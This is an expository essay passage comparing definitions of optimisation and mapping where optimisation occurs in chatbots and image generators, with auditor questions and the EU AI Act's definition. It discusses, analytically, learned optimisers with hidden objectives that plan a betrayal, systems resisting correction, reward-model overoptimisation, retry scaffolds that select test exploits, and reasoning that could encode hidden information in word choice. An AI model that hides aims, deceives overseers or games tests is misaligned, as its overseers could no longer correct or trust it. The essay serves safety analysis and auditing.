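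Bengio and colleagues mention a cheaper experiment, which is to train an existing language model further with the new objective on marked-up data. If its answers became more accurate and less flattering, that would be good evidence for the training method. It would be weaker evidence for the safety argument, which relies on starting from random weights, because the existing model would keep whatever drives it had learned from human text.

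## Rival definitions of optimisation

The people who hold the four positions often mean different things by "optimiser". Karnofsky's route planner compares many routes and picks the fastest, so it is an optimiser if the word means something that searches for a high score. But it isn't one if the word means something that steers events, because it does nothing to get anyone to the destination.

Researchers have proposed four main definitions of optimisation, and five cases show where they differ: a bottle cap, a thermostat, a tree, a chess program, and a solver that finds its answer by algebra in one step. The solver might, for example, find the best price for a stall that sells 100 − p cakes a day at p pence each. The stall's daily takings are p(100 − p) pence, which stop rising when the slope, 100 − 2p, reaches zero. The solver uses this to find the best price, 50 pence, without trying any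 others.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measured optimisation by its results. List every possible outcome, rank them by how much the supposed optimiser prefers them, and count those at least as good as the one that occurred. Then

optimisation power in bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good / all possible outcomes).

Ten coins in a row can land in 1,024 ways. If someone wants as many heads as possible and gets ten, only that one arrangement is at least as good, so the score is −log₂(1/1,024), or 10 bits. With nine heads, eleven arrangements are at least as good, and the score falls to about 6.5 bits. Each extra bit means half as many arrangements are at least as good.

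The score depends on the preference order. For someone who wants tails, ten heads is the worst possible result. All 1,024 arrangements are at least as good, so the score is 0.

The measure also depends on a baseline, which is how likely each outcome would be without optimisation. If the coins land heads 90% of the time, ten heads comes up by default about 35% of the time and scores only 1.5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) includes this default probability in its formula, but a commenter there argued that finding the right default is nearly the whole problem. For example, a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, but to calculate how much easier, one must already know how hard each task is, which is what the measure was supposed to determine.

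The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that gives a person the best world they could wish for and one that gives them a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, though it takes no more effort. This is a problem if the bits are meant to measure the person's ability, but less of a problem if they only measure how narrow a target the result hit.

A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes scores 0.6 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries a version that measures each outcome's value against the worst one, but adding a terrible outcome to the list, even an impossible one, can push the score towards zero. A follow-up later that year proved that the only measure meeting six reasonable-looking requirements is expected utility on some chosen scale.

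A bottle cap scores well if optimisation is measured only in bits. Water in an open bottle would eventually spill or evaporate, so the cap produces a result that would be unlikely without it. Yudkowsky excludes such cases with a further rule, that describing something as an optimiser must let us predict more than any simpler description would. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to suppose that it wants to, and "a rigid lid that fits tightly" is enough to predict everything the cap does. A chess program passes this test, because someone who cannot predict any of its moves can still predict that it will win.

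Under this rule, whether a system is an optimiser depends on who is observing it. Anyone who can do the algebra can predict the cake solver's answer directly, so the solver can count as an optimiser only for people who can't. Yudkowsky accepts this, and notes that a powerful enough mind could predict people by modelling their brains as machinery, without referring to what they want. But this is an awkward property for a safety test, because programmers who understood a dangerous system perfectly would no longer have grounds to call it an optimiser.

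### Internal search and the bottle cap

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, wanted a definition that programmers could check by reading the code before they ran it, because he worried that they might unknowingly train a controller that did its own optimisation. In 2018 he argued against definitions that depend only on results, using the example of the bottle cap, which his colleague Abram Demski had suggested. His other example was his liver. It would be silly to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance, even though the balance would be much lower if the liver stopped working and he earned nothing. A bottle cap can be described simply as "a rigid lid", but a liver is too complicated for such a simple description.

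*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) also uses the bottle cap example, and gives the best-known definition based on structure. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system", regardless of what the system achieves.

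This definition separates being optimised from optimising. The designer of the bottle cap optimised it by considering various ways to close a bottle and choosing one that worked. In the same way, a training algorithm optimises an image classifier by searching through possible weights and keeping those that make fewer errors. The resulting classifier is highly optimised, but it generally does no optimising when it labels a photograph. If training instead produces a network that runs its own search, both the training algorithm and the network are optimisers, and their objectives may differ.

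Hubinger and colleagues illustrate both possibilities with evolution. In their account, plants just follow rules of thumb that evolution has selected, whereas human brains search for ways to reach their own objectives, as in Soares's example of birth control. They offer this only as an analogy and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

In an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger explained why his group had not defined optimisation by behaviour. In his example, developers train a model on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit, then test it on larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere in the middle. One model might have learned to reach the exit and another to reach the arrow. Both would behave identically in training, so the developers could not tell from that behaviour which one they had. Hubinger argued that to predict which kind training will tend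 to produce, one has to ask what kinds of internal structure it favours, such as simple ones.

The example is a good reason to look inside a model, but it does not show that we should look for search. A model that does no search could still have a fixed habit of moving towards green things. Critics of the definition cite a small network trained to open chests with keys. It learned to head for the nearest key, although it was too simple to run an explicit search. They also doubt that humans meet the definition, since probably no part of the brain explicitly stores a single objective.

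The cake solver is an optimiser by this definition if it tries every price from 1p to 99p and keeps the best, but not if it does the algebra, because it then never evaluates a second candidate. Both versions contain the same objective and print the same answer. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their real worry is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

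The definition does not separate tools from agents either. Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimisers, so Google Maps counts as one even though a person decides whether to follow its route.

### Optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as a whole physical system that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, to a smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed. The definition does not require identifying a separate part that does the optimising. A building site with its workers qualifies, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it and still finish the house. A satellite in orbit does not qualify, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

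Flint's main example is a program that finds the square root of two by minimising the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The program starts with a guess and repeatedly moves it downhill. With a step size of 0.05, the rule is

new x = x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2).

Starting from x = 1, the estimate goes to 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393, and approaches 1.414. If someone overwrites 1.393 with 2 while the program is running, the next estimate is 1.2, followed by 1.334 and 1.393 again, and the program ends up with the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a central variable mid-calculation.

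For this function and step size, the basin is smaller than Flint describes, which is every number the computer can store. Any estimate between 0 and about 2.6 leads to 1.414, but overwriting the estimate with −1 leads to −1.414, the other square root of two, and overwriting it with 10 makes the estimates grow without limit. The example still meets the definition, which only requires the basin to be larger than the target.

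Flint compares optimising systems in three respects:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can recover from, and how large they can be. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley unless something blocks it. With a robot there to lift it over barriers, the ball gets to the bottom in many more circumstances.
- Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it optimises. A robot moving a vase divides cleanly. A tree does not, and can regrow even after someone cuts through its trunk.
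- Retargetability is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Changing a few cells of the robot's memory could send the vase to another room, whereas no tiny change would make a ball roll to a different spot in the valley.

The bottle cap fails the definition because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin. A drop outside the bottle also has no tendency to go back in. Flint replies that a person earning money is part of an optimising system, but that asking whether one organ, such as the liver, is doing the optimising may be meaningless, like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

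That reply matters for tools because it means asking whether a program and its surroundings optimise together, not just whether the program does so alone. If a satnav recalculates after each wrong turn and the driver obeys it, the car will reach the same address from thousands of starting points, despite many mistakes. The car, driver and satnav form an optimising system, though the satnav only displays directions.

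### Objections to Flint's definition

One commenter's main objection to Flint was the cake solver, which computes its answer in one go, so it has no intermediate estimate to disturb and no path from worse answers to better ones. Another commenter replied that the computer still goes from a state without the answer to a state with it. The first commenter answered that Flint's definition requires the target states to be among the possible starting states, and that they need not be for the cake solver.

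The result can also depend on how someone describes the system. Suppose a programmer adds a thousand unused variables to a program and has it reset them all to zero at every step. The number of possible starting states becomes enormous while the target stays the same size, so the program now looks like an extremely powerful optimiser.

In a critical review published with *The ground of optimization*, the reviewer points out that physicists and mathematicians already call this kind of target an attractor, and that attractors are everywhere. An unevenly heated metal bar, for example, tends towards an even temperature wherever the heat starts. The reviewer argues that the definition would also make pandemics and runaway global warming "optimisation risks", although they need quite different remedies from AI. The reviewer also thinks the definition leaves out learning. An agent, unlike a ball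 in a valley, can steer many different worlds without having been told which one it is in.

Others objected to the fixed target because someone who wants to travel as fast as possible would always prefer to go faster, and so never reaches a final state. A ranking of states, like Yudkowsky's, would handle this case.

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Krakovna and Kumar tried to define robustness and retargetability precisely. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules, and a pattern of cells can stand for an agent. They call a pattern p robust for a target P within a set of surroundings C if, for every c in C, placing p in c eventually leads to a state in P. One pattern, the "eater", destroys small moving patterns that hit it and returns to its original shape. It is robust for the target "a board with only the eater on it" if the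 surroundings contain only those small patterns heading towards it.

They first thought an empty board would count as an optimising system, because a few stray live cells soon die out. They then realised any finite pattern would count for the same reason, which made the result uninteresting. To exclude such cases, they would need a way to measure how large C is and how small P is, but they had not found one that was clearly right.

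Their work also suggests that robustness and retargetability may conflict. If a small change can give a system a new target, its surroundings might make that change by accident. For example, a computer that runs any calculation written on its input tape is easy to retarget, but it will not reliably finish one calculation if something in its environment can write on the tape.

### Selection and control

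Demski (2019) argued in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimiser" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can construct any option, score it, discard it and try another, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt, and each action it takes has real effects and changes what is possible next.

Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It cannot fly a thousand paths and keep the best, so it has to correct its course as it flies. The missile may contain a simple model of its target's movements, but if it steers by formula, it has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. A thermostat is a much simpler controller, and Demski treats plants as very complicated thermostats. Demski thought Hubinger and colleagues' decision to leave out control was not obviously right, because things start to resemble agents before they contain a search.

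Measuring optimisation is easier for selection. If a program chooses among 1,024 listed options, the list provides the baseline. A missile flies only one path, so counting the alternatives requires imagining what else it might have done.

Selection and control are often nested. A chess program is a controller, since it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by selection, simulating thousands of continuations. How well such a search works in practice depends on how accurate its model of the world is. A route planner with an old map can select the best route on that map and still fail at control by sending a driver to a bridge that closed last year. The nesting can also go the other way, as when engineers use a search in simulation to find a good controller for a robot.

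Some cases are hard to classify as selection or control. A visitor to a new town who tries a different restaurant each night is testing options, as in selection, but also has to eat each meal, even the bad ones. Demski calls this kind of problem control because every choice counts. He also considered whether selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and said he was still somewhat confused about this.

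The definitions classify the five cases as follows:

| Case | Optimisation power | Internal search | Optimising system | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Many bits, but a simpler description is enough | No | No | Neither |
| Thermostat | Some bits, but a simple rule predicts it | No | Yes, with the heater and room | Control |
| Tree | Many bits, if the ranking favours full-grown trees | No | Yes | Control |
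| Chess program | Many bits | Yes | Yes, against weaker opponents | Selection inside control |
| One-step solver | Many bits, unless the observer can do the algebra | No | Disputed | Not selection, and a poor fit for control |

The definitions agree only about the bottle cap and the chess program. The systems in between are the ones that matter for the dispute about tools, because a system without explicit search can still produce highly selected answers or keep returning to a target.

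### No accepted definition

Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, writes in *Defining optimization* that there is currently no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. Its *Optimization* adds that researchers do not agree on the informal idea either. Definitions of "optimisation power" also differ in their units. Yudkowsky measures it as a total number of bits, while Dovetail measures it in bits per unit of time, as in physics, where power is energy per second.

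Dovetail's own proposal, in *Order-theoretic optimization*, is very general. A system is optimising, relative to a given order of all its possible states, if its state moves up that order over time. The system need not contain an optimiser, so a ball rolling downhill counts if lower positions rank higher. The definition needs no fixed target, and it makes attractors plain cases of optimisation, which Dovetail accepts. But any system that never repeats a state moves up the order that ranks later states higher. Dovetail thinks a good definition should deal with such trivial targets, though it does not consider the problem serious.

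In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), Daniel C tries to measure optimisation without relying on an observer. He treats optimisation as lowering the entropy, or disorder, of one part of the world. Total entropy cannot fall, so an agent can lower the entropy of one part only by releasing waste heat, storing a record of the disorder in its own memory, or using information it already has about that part.

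Entropy usually depends on the probabilities someone assigns. Daniel C replaces it with the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the state. A gas with all its particles in one corner has a short description, and a gas spread randomly around the room has a long one, whatever anyone believes about it. This partly answers the complaint about baselines, although the length still depends slightly on the choice of programming language. The measure does not identify a goal, because a state can be simple to describe without anyone or anything preferring it.

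*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) starts from the problem of learned optimisers but tries to define agency rather than optimisation. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) argues that claims about optimisation should refer only to the candidates a system can reach. A program that writes 1,000 slogans and picks the best has found the best of those 1,000, but the best possible slogan may be one it would never write. A system's performance therefore depends on both how good its reachable options are and how well it chooses among them.

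A theorem might eventually connect the behavioural definitions to the structural one. The *Agent structure problem*, as Dovetail calls it, is the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the internal structure of one. The word "probably" is needed because a table listing a good move for every chess position would play well without any search, though it would be far too large to build. If the conjecture is true, tests of behaviour would also give evidence about a model's internal structure. It is still too informal to prove.

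### Which worry needs which definition

Yudkowsky argues that a powerful plan is dangerous whoever carries it out, and this argument depends only on optimisation power. A plan that scores higher than all but one in a trillion possible plans has about 40 bits of optimisation power, and it may work by means that no reader would notice. This is true whether the system found the plan by search or by formula. But the number of bits does not by itself measure danger, as the earlier example of a precise measurement shows.

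The worry about hidden objectives is mainly about internal search. Hubinger and colleagues fear that a model might run a powerful, unintended search, and that this search might have the wrong objective. Demski adds that a planned betrayal, in which a system behaves well until it can safely stop, probably requires explicit planning. A controller without any search could still be badly misaligned, but it would not have planned when to betray its users. Evidence that a model does not search would therefore reduce concern about deliberate deception much more than concern about other kinds of misalignment.

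Flint's definition fits the fear that a system will resist correction, and it is almost the same as Soares's behavioural sense of "wanting". The danger is a system that recovers from every disturbance, including its users' attempts to give it a new target. Robustness to other disturbances can be useful, as when a self-driving car copes with roadworks. It is therefore worth measuring retargetability separately from robustness, along with who can retarget the system.

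The case for tools is easiest to state using Demski's distinction between selection and control. Karnofsky's planner does selection without control. Because it searches with an explicit score, a defender of tools has to concede that it is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but can deny that this makes it dangerous, since it only tries out routes inside the computer. A scaffold that carries out the planner's output adds control, and a user who follows it uncritically adds nearly as much.

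## Where optimisation happens in a deployed text or image generator

A chatbot's answer can depend on several layers of software, and only some of them optimise. To tell which, we can ask what score each layer uses, who supplies that score, and which options the layer compares. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short wedding toast.

### Training and the single pass

The clearest optimiser is the training algorithm. In the notation of the conference slides *2026 ICML Tutorial* (2026), it looks for the weights w that minimise

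f(w) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(w),

where fᵢ(w) is the error on the i-th of n examples. The developers choose how to measure error, and the options are all the possible settings of the weights. Hubinger and colleagues count the algorithm, called gradient descent, as an optimiser, but it stops before anyone asks for a toast.

In a single pass, the trained network turns the text so far into a list of probabilities for the next word. In a raw predictor, these probabilities only estimate how likely each word is to come next, although the list resembles a set of scored options. No part of such a program then searches for the best complete text.

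Beren Millidge calls this amortised optimisation in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*. A direct optimiser compares options afresh for each new problem, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortised optimiser has learned from many solved problems to produce an answer without that comparison. The chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing time, whereas one that has learned to choose moves directly must first be trained on millions of games.

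With more computing power, a direct optimiser gets closer to the best answer, while an amortised one gets closer to the answer most likely given its training data. Millidge argues that a better predictor, asked for a textbook from 2100 on how to make AI safe, would better imitate present-day people guessing what such a book might say. That conflicts with the Astral Codex Ten example, in which a perfect predictor completes the missing paper. The two examples use different ideals of prediction. Millidge's ideal predictor fits the existing data perfectly, whereas the one in Astral Codex Ten is right about texts nobody has written.

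Millidge expects amortised systems to be safer overall, but accepts that a network might learn to run a direct search within a single pass. A powerful search should be hard to fit into a fixed number of layers with no loops. One commenter thought this too confident, because nobody knows what a search requires and such networks can compute a very wide range of functions. Only experiments on trained networks can settle the question.

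### Sampling and written-out reasoning

Sampling picks each word at random according to its probability, but it does not search for the best toast or even the most probable one. Suppose the first word is "To" with probability 0.6 or "Dear" with probability 0.4. The most likely word after "To" has probability 0.3, while "friends" has probability 0.9 after "Dear". A program that always took the most likely next word would start with "To" and produce a pair with probability 0.18, missing "Dear friends", which has probability 0.36. Some translation programs do search for probable sentences by keeping several partial sentences and extending the best ones, but ordinary chatbot sampling keeps only one.

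Written-out reasoning can contain a real search. A model asked for two whole numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21 might write that 4 and 6 give 24, reject them, and try 3 and 7. The test comes from the user's question, the options are the pairs the model writes down, and the same network proposes and judges them. If we count the text as part of the system, the system searches, even if no single pass through the network does. Millidge describes this kind of reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimisation.

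An auditor can read this search, but the text may not show all of it. Millidge points out that earlier passes could encode extra information in their choice of words, which later passes could then use. Ordinary next-word training probably makes this hard to learn. It would be easier in systems with a private scratch pad, since a scratch pad is meant for passing information forward.

The two kinds of text generation also respond differently to interference. If someone changes a word halfway through the toast, a plain model continues from the altered text and does not return to the toast it would otherwise have written. A reasoning model may correct an altered sum, so it comes closer to Flint's definition of an optimising system.

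### Picking the best of 16 outputs

A company that wants better toasts can have the model write 16 and show the user only the one with the highest score. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. The language model is unchanged, and all the extra optimisation happens in the code that picks the highest score.

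Each toast the model could write has a rank u, the fraction of the model's ordinary output that scores lower. If the model writes one toast, u is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Picking the highest-scoring of n toasts multiplies the likelihood of each value of u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, toasts at the very top become 16 times as likely, and those in the middle (u = 0.5) become about 2,000 times less likely.

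The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the selected toasts. It works out as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which equals 2.65 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model can give just two answers, each half the time, the shift cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the program takes. The formula is accurate when the model rarely produces the same output twice, as with toasts of several sentences. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the selected output beats a new, unselected one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for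 n = 16.

Yudkowsky's measure gives a different number because it scores a particular output by how few outputs would be at least as good. The best of 16 toasts, as ranked by the reward model, averages about 4.9 bits. A single unselected toast averages 1.4 bits by chance, so an auditor using this measure would need to subtract that amount.

### When more selection makes the output worse

A reward model only approximates what people want. The toast it scores highest may be excellent or just overrated, and generating more toasts makes an overrated one more likely to appear.

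Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the humans. Its verdicts on pairs of answers provided the data for training smaller reward models. The researchers then selected answers by a small model's score and checked how the large model rated them. As selection increased, the large model's rating first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

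R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL,

and α and β depend on the small reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain is 0.90 at n = 16, peaks at 1.00 around n = 150, and drops to 0.66 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Simple noise in the score can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, with both following bell curves of the same width. A toast that scores 2 points above average will then be 1 point better on average, so picking higher-scoring toasts still improves quality, though only by half as much as the score. Quality falls only if the errors are of another kind, such as a reward model overrating an unusual style that appears only among the highest-scoring toasts.

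*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n has this problem when n is large, and studies a softer version that does not always take the top score. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), ordinary best-of-n got better and then worse as n grew, but a version that penalised outputs unfamiliar to the reward model kept improving.

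Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the useful amount of selection to the amount of data behind the score. They had a reward model with 70 billion weights judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained much smaller reward models on its verdicts. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When K exceeds about log M, further selection risks over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log M, so a thousand times as much data raises the achievable gain by about 41%. In their theory, only comparisons relevant to the request help, so a reward model trained on a million comparisons of computer code may still be a poor judge of toasts.

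### Moving the selection into the weights

Developers can avoid generating 16 toasts for every request by training the model to give high-scoring ones at the first attempt. This usually involves a compromise between reward and staying close to the original model. If p(y) is the original probability of output y, r(y) is its reward and λ sets the penalty for moving away, the ideal result is

new probability of y ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

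Suppose the original model writes a dull toast 90% of the time and a funny one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 2 respectively. If λ = 1, the funny toast's share rises to 45%. If λ = 0.5, it rises to 86%, and the finished model writes the funny toast in most conversations without comparing it with other toasts.

Someone who inspects only the deployed system can find the reward model that best-of-16 sampling uses and the code that picks the highest-scoring output. Training on reward can have a similar effect on the output, but the deployed product need not include the reward model. A commenter on Millidge's post described training on reward as amortised optimisation and best-of-16 as direct optimisation against the same score.

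KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly reinforcement learning and best-of-n optimise. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A model can also change its behaviour a lot without scoring any higher, for example by switching from American to British spelling in every answer.

### Scaffolds that check and retry

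A scaffold can search even if the model never compares options. For example, it might prompt the model for a program, run tests on it, send back the error messages and repeat until the tests pass. Each program is an option, and the tests, which the developer or user writes, provide the score.

Retrying also magnifies the effect of flaws in the tests. Suppose that 2% of attempts solve the problem, 1% pass by exploiting a gap in the tests, and the rest fail. Someone who ran the model once would get an exploit 1% of the time. A scaffold that reruns the model until an attempt passes would end with an exploit one time in three, even though the chance of an exploit on each attempt is still 1%.

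Optimisation by a scaffold is selection if it runs in a closed test environment, but control if the scaffold sends emails or changes a live database. The model's output can also perform the search. For example, a model asked for the best bus timetable may write a program that compares a million timetables.

### How an image generator follows a slope

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and changing it repeatedly, not by comparing finished pictures. Each possible arrangement of pixels x can be given a height, log p(x), which is greater for arrangements that look more like training pictures with the same amount of noise added. The slope at x is the direction of change that raises this height fastest.

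The network has learned to estimate speckle, and *Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that this amounts to estimating the slope:

slope of log p(x) = −(estimated speckle) / √s,

where s is the speckle's current share of the variance in the picture. So removing some of the estimated speckle moves the picture uphill, towards more plausible pictures. *General Binding Affinity Guidance for Diffusion Models in Structure-Based Drug Design* (2024), which applies the method to molecules, gives a complete step. In simpler notation, it is

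new x = (x + b · slope) / √(1 − b) + √b · z,

where b is a small number set by a schedule and z is fresh random noise.

The caption enters through a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, the software sometimes leaves out the caption, so one network learns to estimate the slope both with and without it. When the system makes a picture, it combines the two. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) gives the formula as

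guided slope = γ · (slope with the prompt) + (1 − γ) · (slope without it).

At γ = 0 the system ignores the prompt, and at γ = 1 it uses the plain slope for that prompt. Above 1, it also moves away from what it would have drawn without the prompt. According to *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026), this can make pictures match the prompt better but vary less.

A single made-up number x, for how doglike a picture is, shows both effects. Say that pictures in general cluster around 0, with slope −x, and that pictures of dogs cluster more tightly around 2, with slope 4 − 2x. With γ = 3, the guided slope is

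3(4 − 2x) − 2(−x) = 12 − 4x,

which is zero at x = 3. The system now pulls pictures towards something more doglike than a typical dog. It also pulls twice as steeply as the plain slope for dogs, so the results vary less. This resembles the over-optimisation of a reward model, in that a stronger pull towards "dog" can carry the picture beyond what the user had in mind.

### Whether making a picture is optimisation

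The fresh noise added at each step stops a diffusion model from climbing to the most probable picture. Without extra guidance, the model is meant to produce a typical picture, with details that climbing to the most probable one might smooth away. The most probable single result is often untypical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that happens only about once in 38,000 tries, and most sequences contain around ten tails.

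An image generator's optimisation power is very large when measured against random pixels, because almost no random arrangement of pixels shows a dog in a party hat. If one in 1,024 of the model's unprompted pictures shows such a dog, the prompt accounts for only 10 bits. When a service displays four pictures, the user's choice of one shifts the distribution by a further 0.64 nats (about 0.92 bits).

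It is debatable whether diffusion sampling is internal search. Like gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues count as optimisation, it follows a slope and changes one candidate at a time. But their definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and the diffusion network estimates the slope of log p(x) without ever calculating log p(x) itself. A strict reading of the definition would therefore exclude diffusion sampling. It would also exclude Flint's program for finding the square root of two, because the program's update rule never calculates the function it minimises.

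Flint's definition fits better. Many starting patterns of speckle lead to a picture of a dog in a party hat, and the process can recover if someone disturbs it. If someone scribbles on the half-finished picture while plenty of speckle remains, the later steps can remove the scribble as if it were speckle, or turn it into part of the scene, such as a ribbon on the hat. Either way the result should still be a dog in a hat, though perhaps a different dog. A scribble made just before the last step will probably survive because that step makes only small changes, and one made afterwards will stay because no steps are left to repair it.

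Editing software uses a diffusion model's ability to recover from added noise when it adds speckle to a user's rough sketch and then denoises it into a finished picture. The process is also easy to retarget by changing the prompt halfway through. In Demski's terms, it looks more like control than selection because each step changes the only picture there is, although a bad step has no effect outside the computer. A diffusion model is a useful counterexample to the idea that anything that recovers from disturbance is dangerous, because it keeps returning to its target only for a fixed number of steps, and that target is a picture.

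### The dispute over GPT-4

GPT-4 will shorten a toast for one user and lengthen it for the next. Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher, and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disagreed about whether such a model is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Another commenter had suggested that the definition covers only models that optimise consistently, whereas language models are merely capable of doing so in some contexts.

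Bushnaq replied that gradient descent would fail the same test. It minimises whatever function a programmer supplies and has none of its own, yet Hubinger and colleagues clearly treat it as an optimiser. GPT-4 likewise optimises more or less whatever a user asks for. It usually optimises nothing unless asked, but people also spend time not optimising, and Bushnaq thought this could not disqualify them as optimisers.

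Nostalgebraist answered that gradient descent in general is not an optimiser in the paper's sense. It is a function of two arguments, GD(f, o), where f is the thing to improve and o is the objective. When developers train a network, they choose an error measure as o and keep it fixed, so they run a function of one argument, GDₒ(f). Hubinger and colleagues write about "the base objective" of training and "the mesa-objective" of a learned optimiser, and those phrases make sense only if each optimiser has a fixed objective. GPT-4's objective is left unspecified, like o in GD(f, o), so on this reading GPT-4 is not a learned optimiser.

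Nostalgebraist's reading fits the paper's concern about unintended objectives better, because an open slot for an objective is not itself an objective. But Bushnaq's reading better describes what a model can do once someone fills that slot. If a company instructs an agent to "increase sales" and leaves it running for a year, the model and the instructions together form a system with a fixed objective. A badly chosen instruction can cause that system to do harm, even if the model has no aim of its own.

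The two readings would also lead to different tests. To find a fixed objective in the weights, researchers would vary the instructions and look for an aim that persists. To learn what a model can optimise on request, they would give it hard objectives and measure how well it meets them. A model could do very well on the second test without showing a persistent aim on the first. The first test matters more for models trained on reward, because that training could leave a preference in the weights that no instruction mentions.

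### The layers and the definitions

The four definitions classify the layers as follows. "While it runs" means that the process can recover from a disturbance only until it stops.

| Layer | Optimisation power | Internal search | Optimising system | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on data | Many bits | Yes, over weights | Yes, while it runs | Closer to selection |
| Single pass | Bits that come from earlier training | None by design; needs testing | No | Neither |
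| Word-by-word sampling | Adds none on purpose | No | No | Neither |
| Written-out reasoning | Depends on the task | Yes, if it compares options | Partly, if it corrects errors | Mostly selection |
| Best of 16 | 4.9 bits on average, including luck | Yes, in the selecting code | No | Selection |
| Training on reward | Can be many bits | Yes, during training | Yes, while it runs | Closer to selection |
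| Guided diffusion | Many bits against random pixels | Disputed | Yes, while it runs | Closer to control |
| Scaffold that retries | Grows with the number of attempts | Yes, if it checks attempts | Yes, while it runs | Selection in a test environment, control in the world |

No single row is enough to determine whether "the AI" optimises, because a product can include most of them at once. The same frozen network can be a plain predictor in one product and generate candidates for a powerful search in another, so a safety claim about the network does not automatically apply to the product.

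### Questions for an auditor

An auditor who wants to find the optimisation in a product can ask its developers:

- How many outputs does the system generate for each one it releases, and what chooses among them? The company's logs should show the discarded outputs as well as the winners.
- What data produced the score? People can rate a random sample of winners and ordinary outputs without knowing which are which. If the reward model's scores keep rising with n but people's ratings do not, the company is selecting too hard.
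- Does the score depend only on the output, or also on what happens after someone receives it? A proof checker scores the text of a proof, whereas a sales agent's score depends on what customers do.
- Where is the objective, and who can change it? An instruction in a prompt is easy to read and replace, but a preference left in the weights by training on reward is not.
- What happens if someone alters or stops the process halfway? An agent that restores a deleted file may be helpful, but the auditor should check that it does not also restore an instruction its user has withdrawn.
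- How many times can the system retry, and do failed attempts affect anything outside the test environment?

The answers can change without any new training. Raising n from 16 to 1,000 increases the KL divergence given by the formula from 1.84 to 5.91 nats but doesn't change the language model's weights, so an audit that covers only the weights would miss this change.

### Where European law draws its line

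The European Union's AI Act, which uses none of the four definitions, covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs must be able to influence physical or virtual surroundings. A system may adapt after release but need not, so freezing a model's weights does not take it outside the Act.

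The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these words. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The guidelines require both inference and autonomy, but only a little autonomy is needed. A system that produces an output by itself after a person types something has enough. A chatbot that only answers therefore qualifies as an AI system, even though it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

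The guidelines also exclude systems "used to improve mathematical optimisation" or to speed up and approximate well-established methods, on the grounds that these do not go beyond "basic data processing". One example is a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth, with results similar to those of older methods. Other optimisation software can still count as AI, since the guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make something an AI system, and include optimising a cost function among possible explicit objectives.

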